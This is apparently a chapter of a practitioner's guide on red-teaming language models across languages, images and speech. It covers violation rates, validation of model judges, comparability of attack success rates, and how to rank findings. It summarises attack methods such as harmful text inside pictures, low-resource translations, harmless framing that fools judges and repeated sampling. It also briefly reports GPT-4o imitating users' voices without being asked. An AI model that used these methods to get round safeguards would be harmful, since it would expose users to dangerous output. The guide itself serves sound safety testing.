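To stop GPT-4o from imitating users' voices, OpenAI trained it on a set of approved voices and added a classifier that checks the output and ends the conversation if the voice changes. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests, which used other system voices, human recordings and clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt.

Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. These figures depend heavily on how common the wrong voice was in the test, which OpenAI doesn't report. If half of the test conversations contained it, a precision of 0.96 would mean false alarms in about 4% of the normal ones. In real use, where the wrong voice is rare, nearly all alarms would then be false. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may cut off too many conversations in languages other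 than English. A team should therefore test an output filter on many hours of ordinary conversation in each language and count how often it interrupts.

Some output is also more harmful as speech than as text. OpenAI considered erotic and violent speech more evocative than the same words on a screen, so it blocked requests for such speech in voice mode. Testing this separate rule requires its own harmful and harmless prompts, because a reused text test would count some answers that the voice rule prohibits as acceptable.

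Models that only turn text into speech need testing too. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) found that some of them read harmful text aloud with no safeguard, while speech generators built on audio language models often refused. GPT-4o-mini-audio rejected more than 80% of the harmful sentences in one hate speech dataset. If a product combines a chat model with a separate speech generator, the team has to test whether users can bypass the chat model's refusals and reach the generator.

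### Does adding an image make a model less safe?

In 2025, the evidence on this question was mixed. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025), 26 experienced testers wrote 363 pairs of English prompts. Each pair used the same tactic once with an image and once in text alone. Seventeen people then rated the 2,904 answers from four models for harm.

| Model | Text alone | With an image |
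|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14% | 7% |
| Pixtral 12B | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 32% | 45% |
| All four | 35% | 31% |

The percentages are shares of individual ratings, and they count even a "mildly harmful" rating as a successful attack. Images made little difference on average, but attack success fell by 22 percentage points for GPT-4o and rose by 13 for Qwen VL Plus. The average also combines three kinds of image prompt. In 211 of the 363 prompts, the harmful words were typed and the picture was harmless. In 89, the harmful words were inside the picture, and in the other 63 the picture itself was harmful.

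The pattern doesn't seem to last from one model generation to the next. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports results for the same prompts on newer models, and GPT-5 failed about equally often with images (27%) and without (26%). The size of the change since GPT-4o is uncertain, because this paper lists a text-only rate of 4% for GPT-4o, while the earlier one lists 30%. But *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) also found almost no difference for GPT-5, with rates of 19% and 18%. A result for images is therefore a poor baseline unless it comes from the model under test or its direct predecessor and was measured in the same way.

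The third paper also repeated the prompts in Mexican Spanish, with human translators and native-speaking raters. The worst-performing model differed between the two languages. With images, Pixtral Large failed 46% of the time in English and 31% in Spanish, while Qwen Omni failed 32% of the time in English and 35% in Spanish. Role-play attacks were less effective in Spanish, while attacks with openly harmful images were somewhat more effective.

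A different group of nine people rated each language, so part of the change could come from one group being more lenient. But that would tend to move all the models' ratings in the same direction, so it is unlikely to explain why two models changed places.

### Harm in the picture and harm in the words

The three Ford papers mix harmful pictures paired with innocent questions and harmful questions paired with innocent pictures, though a model may handle the two quite differently. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) separates them in a set of 100,440 image-text pairs in ten languages. In 49,440 pairs, most of the harm is in the picture and the question looks safe. In the other 51,000, the question is harmful and the picture is a harmless illustration of the subject, such as an ordinary office for a question about fraud.

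They started in English and translated the questions. When a picture contained words, they redrew it in the new language and script. Reviewers discarded 45,000 candidate pairs and corrected more than 18,000 of the rest.

Shi and colleagues tested 11 open models that people can run themselves, and then three stronger ones, including Google's Gemini-3. They compared English and Chinese with the other eight languages, which were Arabic, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish. The violation rates were:

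| Models | Main source of harm | English and Chinese | Eight other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 open models | Picture | 34.4% | 31.7% |
| 11 open models | Words | 44.1% | 47.9% |
| Three stronger models | Picture | 25.0% | 21.9% |
| Three stronger models | Words | 17.6% | 29.8% |

The two differences between languages are in opposite directions and nearly cancel out. Over the whole set, the open models failed 39.3% of the time in English and Chinese and 40.0% in the other languages, so a team that looked only at those totals would conclude that language hardly mattered.

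When the harm was in the words, safety training probably worked better in English and Chinese. The gap between these two and the other languages widened from 2.5 to 11.9 points over three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Violation rates in the other languages fell from 70.3% to 35.7%, but English and Chinese improved faster.

When the picture carried the harm, models gave dangerous answers less often in the other eight languages than in English, probably because a model must understand the picture to give a dangerous answer, and may do this better in English. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a model understood a harmful picture with English text and answered dangerously, but misread the Arabic version and gave an off-topic answer. If this explanation is right, the rate in the other eight languages could rise as models learn to read pictures better.

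Failure rates also varied with the type of picture. Among pairs with harmful pictures, the open models failed on 21% when the picture had no text, 35% when it showed only text, and 40% when it had both text and other imagery. The stronger models' failure rates followed the same order.

The differences within each column don't show that harmful words are more dangerous than harmful pictures, because the two halves of the set contain different requests, and the choice of requests strongly affects the results. With harmful words in English and Chinese, one model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, failed on 13% of the prompts from an older dataset and 74% of the newly written ones. The comparison between languages is sounder because it uses translations of the same prompts, but none of the ten languages is as short of data as Yoruba or Amharic. It is also weakened by the scoring of answers about harmful pictures,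 for which the model judge was given the question and the answer but not the picture.

Video adds movement and timing to images. *Safety for Whom?* uses clips filmed from the user's point of view, as if by a camera in a pair of glasses, with questions in text or synthetic speech. Each clip and question has a reference answer that names the intended action, who or what it could harm, how, and with what consequence. The reference answer can include up to three other harms, since a model that warns of a burn instead of a fire may also be right. It is the same for text and speech, so the team can compare the two fairly. The model that drafts it sees only one frame per second and could miss anything that happens between frames. A team that tests for sudden dangers should check the full clip.

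### When a model can't read the picture

A model can have a low violation rate on pictures of text just because it can't read them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) call this "safety-by-failure" in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. They tested three open models in 12 languages, with the harmful request either typed or written inside a picture.

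Two of the models, PALO and PARROT, had learned languages other than English late, mostly from translated instructions. PALO gave unsafe answers to up to 35% of requests when the picture contained English text, but to only 0% to 4% when the text was in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu. It refused almost none of the requests in those three languages, and instead described scenes that weren't there or wrote nonsense. The pattern was similar for typed requests, where unsafe answers were least common in the languages the model handled worst.

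The third model, Qwen3-VL, was trained on many languages throughout, and it showed the opposite pattern for typed requests. It gave unsafe answers to 3% of requests in English and 16% in Bengali. Malik and colleagues conclude that the model's better understanding exposed a weakness that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

They also consider Qwen3-VL genuinely safe with pictures of text, because it refused in every language. The results only partly support this. Depending on the languages of the picture and the question, it gave unsafe answers 5% to 16% of the time and refused 4% to 21% of the time. For every combination, at least 63% of its answers were therefore neither unsafe nor refusals, and some of those may also come from misreading.

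As with typed prompts, the team can use harmless requests to check whether the model understands. For each language and form, the team can put harmless text in the same kind of picture and ask the model about it.

Malik and colleagues also tested images that a computer search had altered to make a model fail. Images optimised in one language caused failures in others too, so a team that finds such a weakness in English should assume it exists in every language until tests show otherwise.

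### Why two passes can hide a failure

If a team tests all its languages in text but tests images only in English, good results on both don't show that images are safe in the other languages. Derner and Batistič (2025) provide direct evidence of this in *Beyond Words*. They translated harmful prompts from English into six languages and delivered each version as text and as a picture of the text, both with and without a well-known jailbreak. They used three samples of 140 prompts on three models of the time.

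These are some of their violation rates without the jailbreak:

| Model and language | English text | Other language, text | English, picture | Other language, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, Valencian | 1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Slovenian | 1% | 2% | 5% | 21% |
| Qwen2-VL, Slovenian | 2% | 9% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Slovenian | 11% | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Valencian | 11% | 3% | 4% | 6% |

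If the team accepts violation rates up to 5%, GPT-4.1-mini passes in Valencian text and English pictures but fails badly in Valencian pictures. Switching from English to Slovenian lowered Llama 4 Scout's violation rate, and so did switching from text to a picture, but doing both doubled it.

The extra failure that comes from the combination is

extra = (other language, picture − other language, text) − (English, picture − English, text)

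For GPT-4.1-mini in Valencian, this is (32 − 1) − (5 − 1), or 27 percentage points. It would be zero if the effects of language and picture were additive. Testing language or picture alone can't measure it, because the formula needs all four rates.

In Valencian, GPT-4.1-mini's refusals fell 32 points, from 83% for text to 51% for pictures, while its harmful answers rose 31 points. Most of the lost refusals therefore seem to have become harmful answers rather than confused ones, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The model's refusals may depend on cues that either familiar wording or typed text can supply, and a picture in Valencian has neither. Derner and Batistič did not test this explanation. They used machine translation with spot checks and a single model judge, so the exact rates are less certain than the size of the change.

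Adding the jailbreak to the picture often lowered GPT-4.1-mini's violation rate, which fell from 32% to 21% in Valencian. A team that tested only the two together would have underestimated how often the model fails.

The effect of sound can also depend on the language. In the recordings by Savoldi and colleagues, adding background noise to a written request raised the odds of an unsafe or borderline answer about 2.7 times as much in Spanish as in English.

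Even a harmless picture can turn a pass into a failure. Shi and colleagues took the harmful questions from their set and sent them to three open models with different pictures attached:

| Picture sent with the harmful question | English and Chinese | Eight other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 28% |
| Random noise | 34% | 36% |
| Harmless picture of the subject | 44% | 48% |

Some of the questions refer to the picture and make less sense without one, which may have lowered the rates in the first row. But random noise doesn't supply the missing subject either, and it still raised the average rate by 15 points in English and Chinese. Testing the text alone and checking whether the harmless pictures are acceptable could both give good results, even if the model fails when a user sends the two together.

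Testing every combination in depth takes too much work, but a brief check of each is feasible. With ten languages and four input types, testing languages and input types separately covers all ten languages in text and the other three input types in English, which leaves 27 of the 40 combinations untested. Running thirty harmful prompts in each of those would take 810 prompts. If a combination has a violation rate of 10%, the team has a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 32%, the rate for the Valencian pictures, it is almost certain to see several. As with the quick checks of third-tier languages, a clean result rules out only a high violation rate. Any combination that fails should get a full set of prompts, including harmless ones in the same language and input type.

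## Scoring answers across languages and input types

A low violation rate in Telugu can mean that the model refused, that it wrote nonsense, or that the scorer missed the harm. To tell these apart, the team has to agree on scoring rules before testing starts, then check whether the scorers in each language apply them correctly.

### What to settle before testing

Scoring starts with a written policy on what the model must not do and which country's laws and customs apply. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-language test by government AI safety institutes in which some problems came from unclear rules. For example, an annotator scored the Cantonese answers under Canadian law. One prompt relied on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* being under copyright, but its Canadian copyright expired in 2016, so there was no copyright to violate.

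The rules also have to cover warnings. Under the test's guidelines, the same annotator had to accept an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because it included a warning. Another answer contained no harmful advice but failed because it lacked a warning. A better rule is that a warning doesn't make harmful help acceptable.

With severity levels, less depends on a single yes-or-no decision. South Korea's four reviewers disagreed about several answers and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading, so they recommended using several grades. The threshold for a violation can also depend on the subject. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) counted steps towards building a weapon or hacking a system as a violation even if they wouldn't work. They counted fake news only if it could cause harm, which excluded obvious jokes.

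Each answer then gets one of four labels:

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines the request and doesn't comply at any point, with or without reasons or legal alternatives |
| Harmful help | Gives something that serves the harmful aim, even after a warning |
| Harmless answer | Doesn't refuse, but gives nothing that serves the aim |
| Nonsense | Is garbled or off topic, or repeats the prompt |

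Scorers who look for a phrase such as "I can't" will miss many refusals. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models in the joint test tended to avoid blunt refusals, which speakers of these languages may find impolite. Scorers should also record the language of each answer. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score largely measured its answers in English.

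### How to count nonsense

In this invented example, a team sends 200 harmful requests in English and in Swahili, then repeats the Swahili test on the next version of the model:

| Test | Refusal | Harmful help | Harmless answer | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 170 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Swahili, current version | 80 | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| Swahili, next version | 117 | 44 | 29 | 10 |

The violation rate depends on what the team does with the nonsense:

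| Test | Counted as safe | Counted as unsafe | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Swahili, current version | 15% | 50% | 23% |
| Swahili, next version | 22% | 27% | 23% |

The next version writes much better Swahili, but the share of its intelligible answers that give harmful help has not changed. The model will seem more dangerous than before if nonsense is scored as safe, and much safer if it is scored as unsafe.

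Counting unintelligible answers as safe gives the share of requests that lead to harmful help today. Excluding them gives a rough estimate of what that share will be once the model learns the language, although the intelligible answers may come mostly from the easier prompts. The team can avoid arguing over which method to use by publishing all four counts.

Published studies score nonsense answers in opposite ways. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to imitate another model's refusals. They calculated the violation rate by dividing unsafe answers by all prompts, which in effect counts nonsense as safe. One model's violation rate barely changed, from 12.5% to 13.9%, and the difference could be due to chance. But its safe answers fell significantly because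 more answers had become invalid, which the violation rate alone would not show.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the joint test, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It instead calculated the pass rate over all tasks, including those that annotators marked "NA" because nobody could assess them. An agent that broke down therefore lost points as if it had behaved unsafely. The exercise also scored comprehensibility and made-up content separately from safety, so readers can see part of the reason for a low pass rate.

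### The joint test in ten languages

Singapore led the joint test, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The institutes ran the tests up to February 2025, first published the report that June and posted it again in January 2026. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. In the report, they labelled the models Model A and Model B but did not identify which was which.

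The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from three public datasets, using both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. The full set for one language had 699 prompts in five harm areas: 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People then judged the same answers, and their label was final when the two disagreed.

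On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Most other languages did slightly worse than English, but all stayed within about 10–15% of it. Languages with plenty of data, such as Japanese and Mandarin, also lagged behind English. In privacy, however, English did worse than some other languages, with an acceptable rate about 8% below the best language's for Model A and about 14% below for Model B.

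Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Japan's team found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, compared with 33% and 23% for the other model. The team testing Korean counted 127 cases in which an attack worked in only one of the two languages because the model's answers differed. Of these, 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English.

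Resistance also varied widely by type of attack. In French, both models resisted more than 90% of attacks that disguised forbidden words, but only 20% of those that manipulated the output format.

Models also gave warnings and then helped anyway. The report describes this in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, and gives examples in French and English. When asked how to remove an anti-theft tag from a shirt, a model explained in French that this could be illegal, then listed several methods. Such answers were the most common reason people and the model judge disagreed, because the judge often accepted the warning and overlooked the help that followed.

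The two disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six languages:

| Language | Disagreement | A problem that annotators described |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | The judge missed many refusals and violations |
| Telugu | 15.0% | It accepted step-by-step harmful advice that ended with a note on ethics |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | It passed answers that leaked part of a secret |
| Farsi | 8.9% | It overlooked refusals unless they came at the start |
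| French | 8.3% | It sometimes treated a warning as sufficient |
| Korean | 6.7% | Many borderline answers also divided the human reviewers |

These rates aren't fully comparable across languages. The Farsi prompts did not include the jailbreak set, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes used it. The French figure seems to include disagreements over refusals, because in 97% of French cases people and the judge agreed on whether the answer was acceptable.

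The report's figures come from a single run per language. The institutes had repeated some tests beforehand in a few languages and considered the results consistent. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi and Telugu had one each. According to Japan's team, the annotators could also see the model's identity and the judge's verdict, which may have influenced their labels. If so, the true disagreement is probably higher. Seah and colleagues used two model judges in the follow-up, but again let the annotators see the verdicts.

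The jailbreak results are also weakened because the institutes put the system's instructions and the attack into one message, which gave the models less indication of which instructions took priority. Some translations also changed the request. For example, the Malay version of an English prompt about forging handwriting asked more neutrally about copying it. The rates are therefore weak evidence about today's products, but the scoring problems would affect any multilingual test.

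### Checking the model judge in each language

High overall agreement can hide a judge that misses most violations. Japan's team compared the judge with human labels on 400 answers from each model to one set of prompts:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Violations the judge caught | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on what was acceptable | 90% | 95% |

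The judge agreed with people more often about Model 2, yet it missed a larger share of that model's violations. Agreement was high mainly because most answers were acceptable. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is 0.62 for Model 1 and 0.52 for Model 2, which reverses the order of the two models. The judge raised no false alarms, so its warnings can be trusted, and Japan's team considered it promising as a screening tool for that reason. But a screening tool should let people skip the answers it passes, and here those answers contained more than half of all the violations.

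Many researchers never check their judge in the languages where it is most likely to fail. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in several languages or in low-resource ones. In 23 of the papers, researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only in English. Of the four papers on safety or toxicity, three reported no such check. One reviewed paper tested judges across 25 languages and found a kappa of only about 0.3 for consistency, with the worst results in low-resource languages. Larger judges and multilingual training did not directly solve the problem.

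Some checks that look multilingual reveal little. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with people on 300 answers, ten for each combination of model and language, and found a 4.6% discrepancy. For the low-resource languages, however, people labelled English machine translations of the answers, so they would have missed any harmful detail lost in translation.

A sounder check uses at least two fluent speakers per language, who label answers without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels. They also need to know the subject well enough to tell whether code works or a chemical procedure is dangerous. The team first measures how often the speakers agree. If they often disagree, the team should clarify the rules before attributing errors to the judge.

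Reviewers should read some of the answers the judge passed, as well as those it flagged. Suppose a judge flags 20 of 1,000 Telugu answers, and reviewers confirm 18 of them as violations. They then read a random 200 of the 980 answers it passed and find six more violations. At that rate, the judge missed about 29 violations among the 980, so it caught only 18 of about 47, or 38%. Because this estimate rests on six cases, the number missed could be anywhere from about 14 to 63, but even 14 would put the violation rate above the judge's 2%.

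The check yields two error rates, the share of violations the judge misses and the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags. *Comparison requires valid measurement* shows how they affect the result:

measured rate = (share caught × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

In the next example, the judge has the same false alarm rate in both languages but misses far more violations in Telugu:

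| Language | True violation rate | Violations caught | False alarm rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 95% | 2% | 11.3% |
| Telugu, equally safe | 10% | 50% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Telugu, half as safe | 20% | 50% | 2% | 11.6% |

If the model is equally safe in both languages, Telugu looks much safer. If it gives harmful help twice as often in Telugu, the two languages look almost the same. The team can correct the measured rate by turning the formula around:

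true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (share caught − false alarm rate)

For the last row, this gives (11.6 − 2) / (50 − 2), or 20%. The correction works only with error rates from the same language and is unreliable if those rates were estimated from only a few violations.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still give a misleading comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which a judge is right 80% of the time on two systems that both give harmful answers half the time. The judge marks 60% of one system's answers as harmful and 46% of the other's, because it makes different kinds of errors on each.

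A judge can also become unreliable when the model or the attack changes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the violations, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were not violations. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. Surrounding harmful text with harmless framing changed the chat models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, and a single refusal sentence at the start explained much of the effect. Warnings exposed the same weakness in the joint test. The specialised classifier resisted such changes, but an automated search with access to its weights fooled it on 21 of 30 answers.

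*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that false alarms accumulate when an attacker tries many times. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of refusals as successful attacks, and its errors are independent. If a program makes 50 attempts at each request and the model refuses every one, the judge will still report at least one success for about 64% of the requests. People should therefore read the supposed successes from any automated search before the team records them.

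The same check is necessary for each input type. Shi and colleagues' judge scored answers about harmful pictures without seeing the pictures, and OpenAI's text classifier scored transcripts of GPT-4o's speech. To validate the judge for spoken Hindi, people should listen to the recordings and label both the words and the sound. If the judge does worse on spoken Hindi than on typed Hindi, the team can give it the audio or have people score those answers.

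The Frontier Model Forum advises reporting results by language, dialect or script, by harm area, and by attack method, along with how much the raters disagreed. In a language where the automated judge fails its check, people have to score the answers, even if that means the team can test fewer prompts.

### What an attack success rate measures

Two studies that count different things aren't comparable, even with a well-validated judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* says that a fair comparison needs rates that describe comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Many published comparisons don't meet the first condition. In one, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a competing attack, but they counted their own as successful if the best of 392 answers was harmful, while the other had a single answer per request. With 392 independent attempts,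 an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

Repeating a plain harmful request can work almost as well as an elaborate jailbreak. When researchers sent such requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers more varied, at least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on this model with a slightly different judge. However, it is doubtful that all the requests were harmful. Of ten about political activities, complying with only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

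Benchmarks such as HarmBench standardise scoring by prescribing a single evaluator for everyone, which removes one source of variation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that this is not enough, because the same evaluator can make more errors on one model than on another.

Wan and colleagues provide evidence for this objection. They ran eight evaluators from published research on the same 1,040 English answers from two Llama models. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. These were the results of two of the evaluators and of the human annotator:

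| Scorer | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer than the human labels did, largely because it missed harmful answers about misinformation. OpenAI Moderation made the model look less safe, mostly by flagging refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. One annotator supplied all the human labels, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth.

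Wan and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to whether success means that the model did what the request said or that its answer could cause harm. A silly fake news story is a success only in the first sense. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. With one judge's scores from 1 to 5, counting everything from 3 upwards as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5 gave 1.3%.

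The rates are still useful for identifying large differences, which remain when the evaluator changes. With all eight evaluators, removing a model's ability to refuse worked far better than adding a computer-generated string to the prompt, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A difference of a few points between two studies usually means little. Within one programme, a team can make smaller differences meaningful by keeping the prompts, number of attempts, cutoff and judge the same, and by rechecking the judge's errors on each model version.

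Using several evaluators can also reduce the work of human review. The eight evaluators agreed on all but 112 of the 1,040 answers, and those 112 contained 39 of the 48 violations that the annotator found. A team can have people review the disputed answers first, but they still need to check a sample of the others, especially in languages where all the evaluators may share the same weakness.

Scoring the request and the answer separately makes the two meanings of success easier to handle. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a data company that sells red teaming, does this. Graders score the request before they read the answer, because an ambiguous request looks malicious next to a dangerous answer and innocent next to a harmless one. They then score how much closer the answer brings the user to causing harm, by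 asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code, while one who gets working code only has to choose a target.

The two scores together set the severity, from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). A working tool that scans for weaknesses is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if they named a victim. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. For attacks spread over several messages, graders score the whole conversation, since harmless-looking answers can add up to a working tool.

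In a multilingual programme, the request score can also help reveal bad translations. If English-speaking graders rate a request as clearly malicious and Malay-speaking graders rate its translation as innocent, the team should correct the prompt before comparing the answers. The ratings could differ in this way if, for example, "forge" is translated as "copy".

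## Turning early findings into priorities

A first round of testing can produce hundreds of harmful answers, and developers will have time to fix only some of the weaknesses behind them. The team has to learn more about each finding before ranking it, because a shocking answer may be impossible to reproduce and a dull one may be typical of thousands.

### From one harmful answer to a priority

Imagine that a tester asks in Swahili for a text message that impersonates a bank, and the model writes it. The team could follow up like this:

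| Step | What the team does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce it | Sends the same request ten times to the same model version | Six answers contain a usable message |
| Vary it | Changes the bank, the wording and the stated reason | The failure doesn't depend on one phrase |
| Find its extent | Sends a set of fraud requests in Swahili, English and other cells | The model fails 55% of the time in Swahili text and 60% in English text |
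| Judge severity | Asks a fraud specialist and a Swahili speaker to score the answers | 3 out of 5 |
| Name a likely cause | Compares the cells | The model is bad at refusing fraud in general |
| Assign an owner | Gives the problem to whoever handles fraud in safety training | One person has to report back by an agreed date |

Without the English test, the team would probably have blamed the language and passed the finding to the people who collect Swahili training data.

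One safe repeat is not enough to dismiss a finding. If a model gives the harmful answer 30% of the time, there is a 34% chance that three repeats will all be safe, but only a 3% chance that ten will be. Low-resource languages need more repeats. Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompts ten times in each of ten languages and found that models were more likely to give a mix of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt in low-resource languages.

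The team should record how serious a failure is separately from how widespread it is. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), experts score each confirmed finding from 1 to 10 for severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Breadth here means how easily similar prompts trigger the same failure.

A programme with many findings may want to use a language model to judge their severity. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested eight models on 240 reports of software flaws whose severity the vendor and the reporter had already agreed on, and found that the models' errors were systematic, not random. Random errors do limited damage to a ranking, but a model that consistently overrates some kinds of report moves them up the repair queue without anybody noticing. A multilingual team could check for this by having the model rate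 two reports of the same failure, one in fluent English and one in rougher English.

Outside testers can't assign a finding to an owner inside the AI company. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports from his non-profit, FAR.AI, which tests models before release. But he says they dispute the severity of the findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. A contract for outside testing could at least require the company to name an owner for each finding and give its reasons when it lowers a severity score.

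### How an imitated voice became a measurement

In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI already saw voice generation as a risk because criminals could use a cloned voice for fraud. But these incidents involved no attacker, so the company also had to decide how the assistant should sound in ordinary conversation.

Ahmad and colleagues describe the answer to voice imitation as partly a matter of user experience, in that the assistant should keep to its preset voices. This rule is easier to test than a ban on imitation because a program only has to compare the output with the preset voice. A program that looks for imitation has to compare the output with the user's voice, and will miss imitations of anyone else.

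OpenAI enforced the rule through training and an output classifier. The classifier blocks wrong voices in the product and can also count them in tests, which made the finding measurable.

The classifier's perfect detection score in OpenAI's tests is hard to interpret, because the company doesn't say how many deviations there were. Even if there were 100 and the classifier caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. OpenAI says unintended voice generation remains a weakness of the model itself, but it doesn't report how often the model deviated before and after training, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

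A finding that isn't a failure can also lead to a measurement. Testers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in simple codes such as Base64. OpenAI then studied whether the model could encode text so that another model could decode it.

### Ranking four cells

Suppose a team has followed up its findings and has four cells to rank. One simple method is to multiply each cell's violation rate, severity and share of use. Another leaves out share of use, because an attacker can choose the language.

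| Cell | Violation rate | Severity (1 to 5) | Share of use | Score with use | Score without use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text, fraud | 60% | 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Swahili text, fraud | 55% | 3 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 1.65 |
| English image, self-harm | 40% | 5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Swahili speech, self-harm | 70% | 5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 3.50 |

Leaving out use moves Swahili speech from last place to first.

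The argument about attackers fits fraud better than self-harm. A fraudster can write in whichever language works, so if developers fixed only English, anyone with a translation tool could still exploit a 55% failure rate. The two fraud cells should be repaired together. But someone looking for a way to hurt themselves will usually use their own language. For self-harm, the score without use measures the danger to each person who makes such a request, which is greater for the Swahili speaker than for the English speaker with a picture. A developer may owe both the same protection even though one group is much smaller.

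Multiplying by severity also treats a 5 as only 1.67 times as bad as a 3. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft five-level scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each step in the example meant three times as much harm, severities 3 and 5 would become 9 and 81. With use included, English images would then rank first at 4.9, ahead of English text (2.7), Swahili speech (1.1) and Swahili text (0.25).

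Anthropic's draft adds scores instead of multiplying them, so one small number can't outweigh the rest the way a 2% share of use does in the example. The four scores cover how much capability a jailbreak gives attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easily attackers can find it. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest level regardless of its other scores. Staff can raise the calculated level, for instance when no fix is expected soon, but they can't lower it.

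A finding's severity can change even if the model's behaviour doesn't. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest severity level. Old findings therefore need rescoring before each round of red teaming.

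The violation rate can hide differences between prompts. A rate of 60% can mean that 60 of 100 requests always succeed, or that all 100 succeed 60% of the time. In the second case, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed with every request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a test with 100 harmful prompts. Making the model's answers more random barely changed the average success rate, except at the highest settings, but it made the rates for individual prompts much more varied.

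Violation rates also leave out how often people make harmful requests, which makes accidents look rarer than they are. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a request for help with fraud and the model complies 60% of the time, while it imitates a user's voice in one ordinary conversation in 1,000. Voice imitation would have a rate of 0.1%, compared with 60% for fraud, but would happen about 17 times as often.

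The team can deal with some of these problems by ranking the cells in several ways. In the example, self-harm in English images comes first or second whether or not the ranking accounts for use, and on either severity scale. The team can start there while it debates the rest.

### Separating a weak model from a hard language

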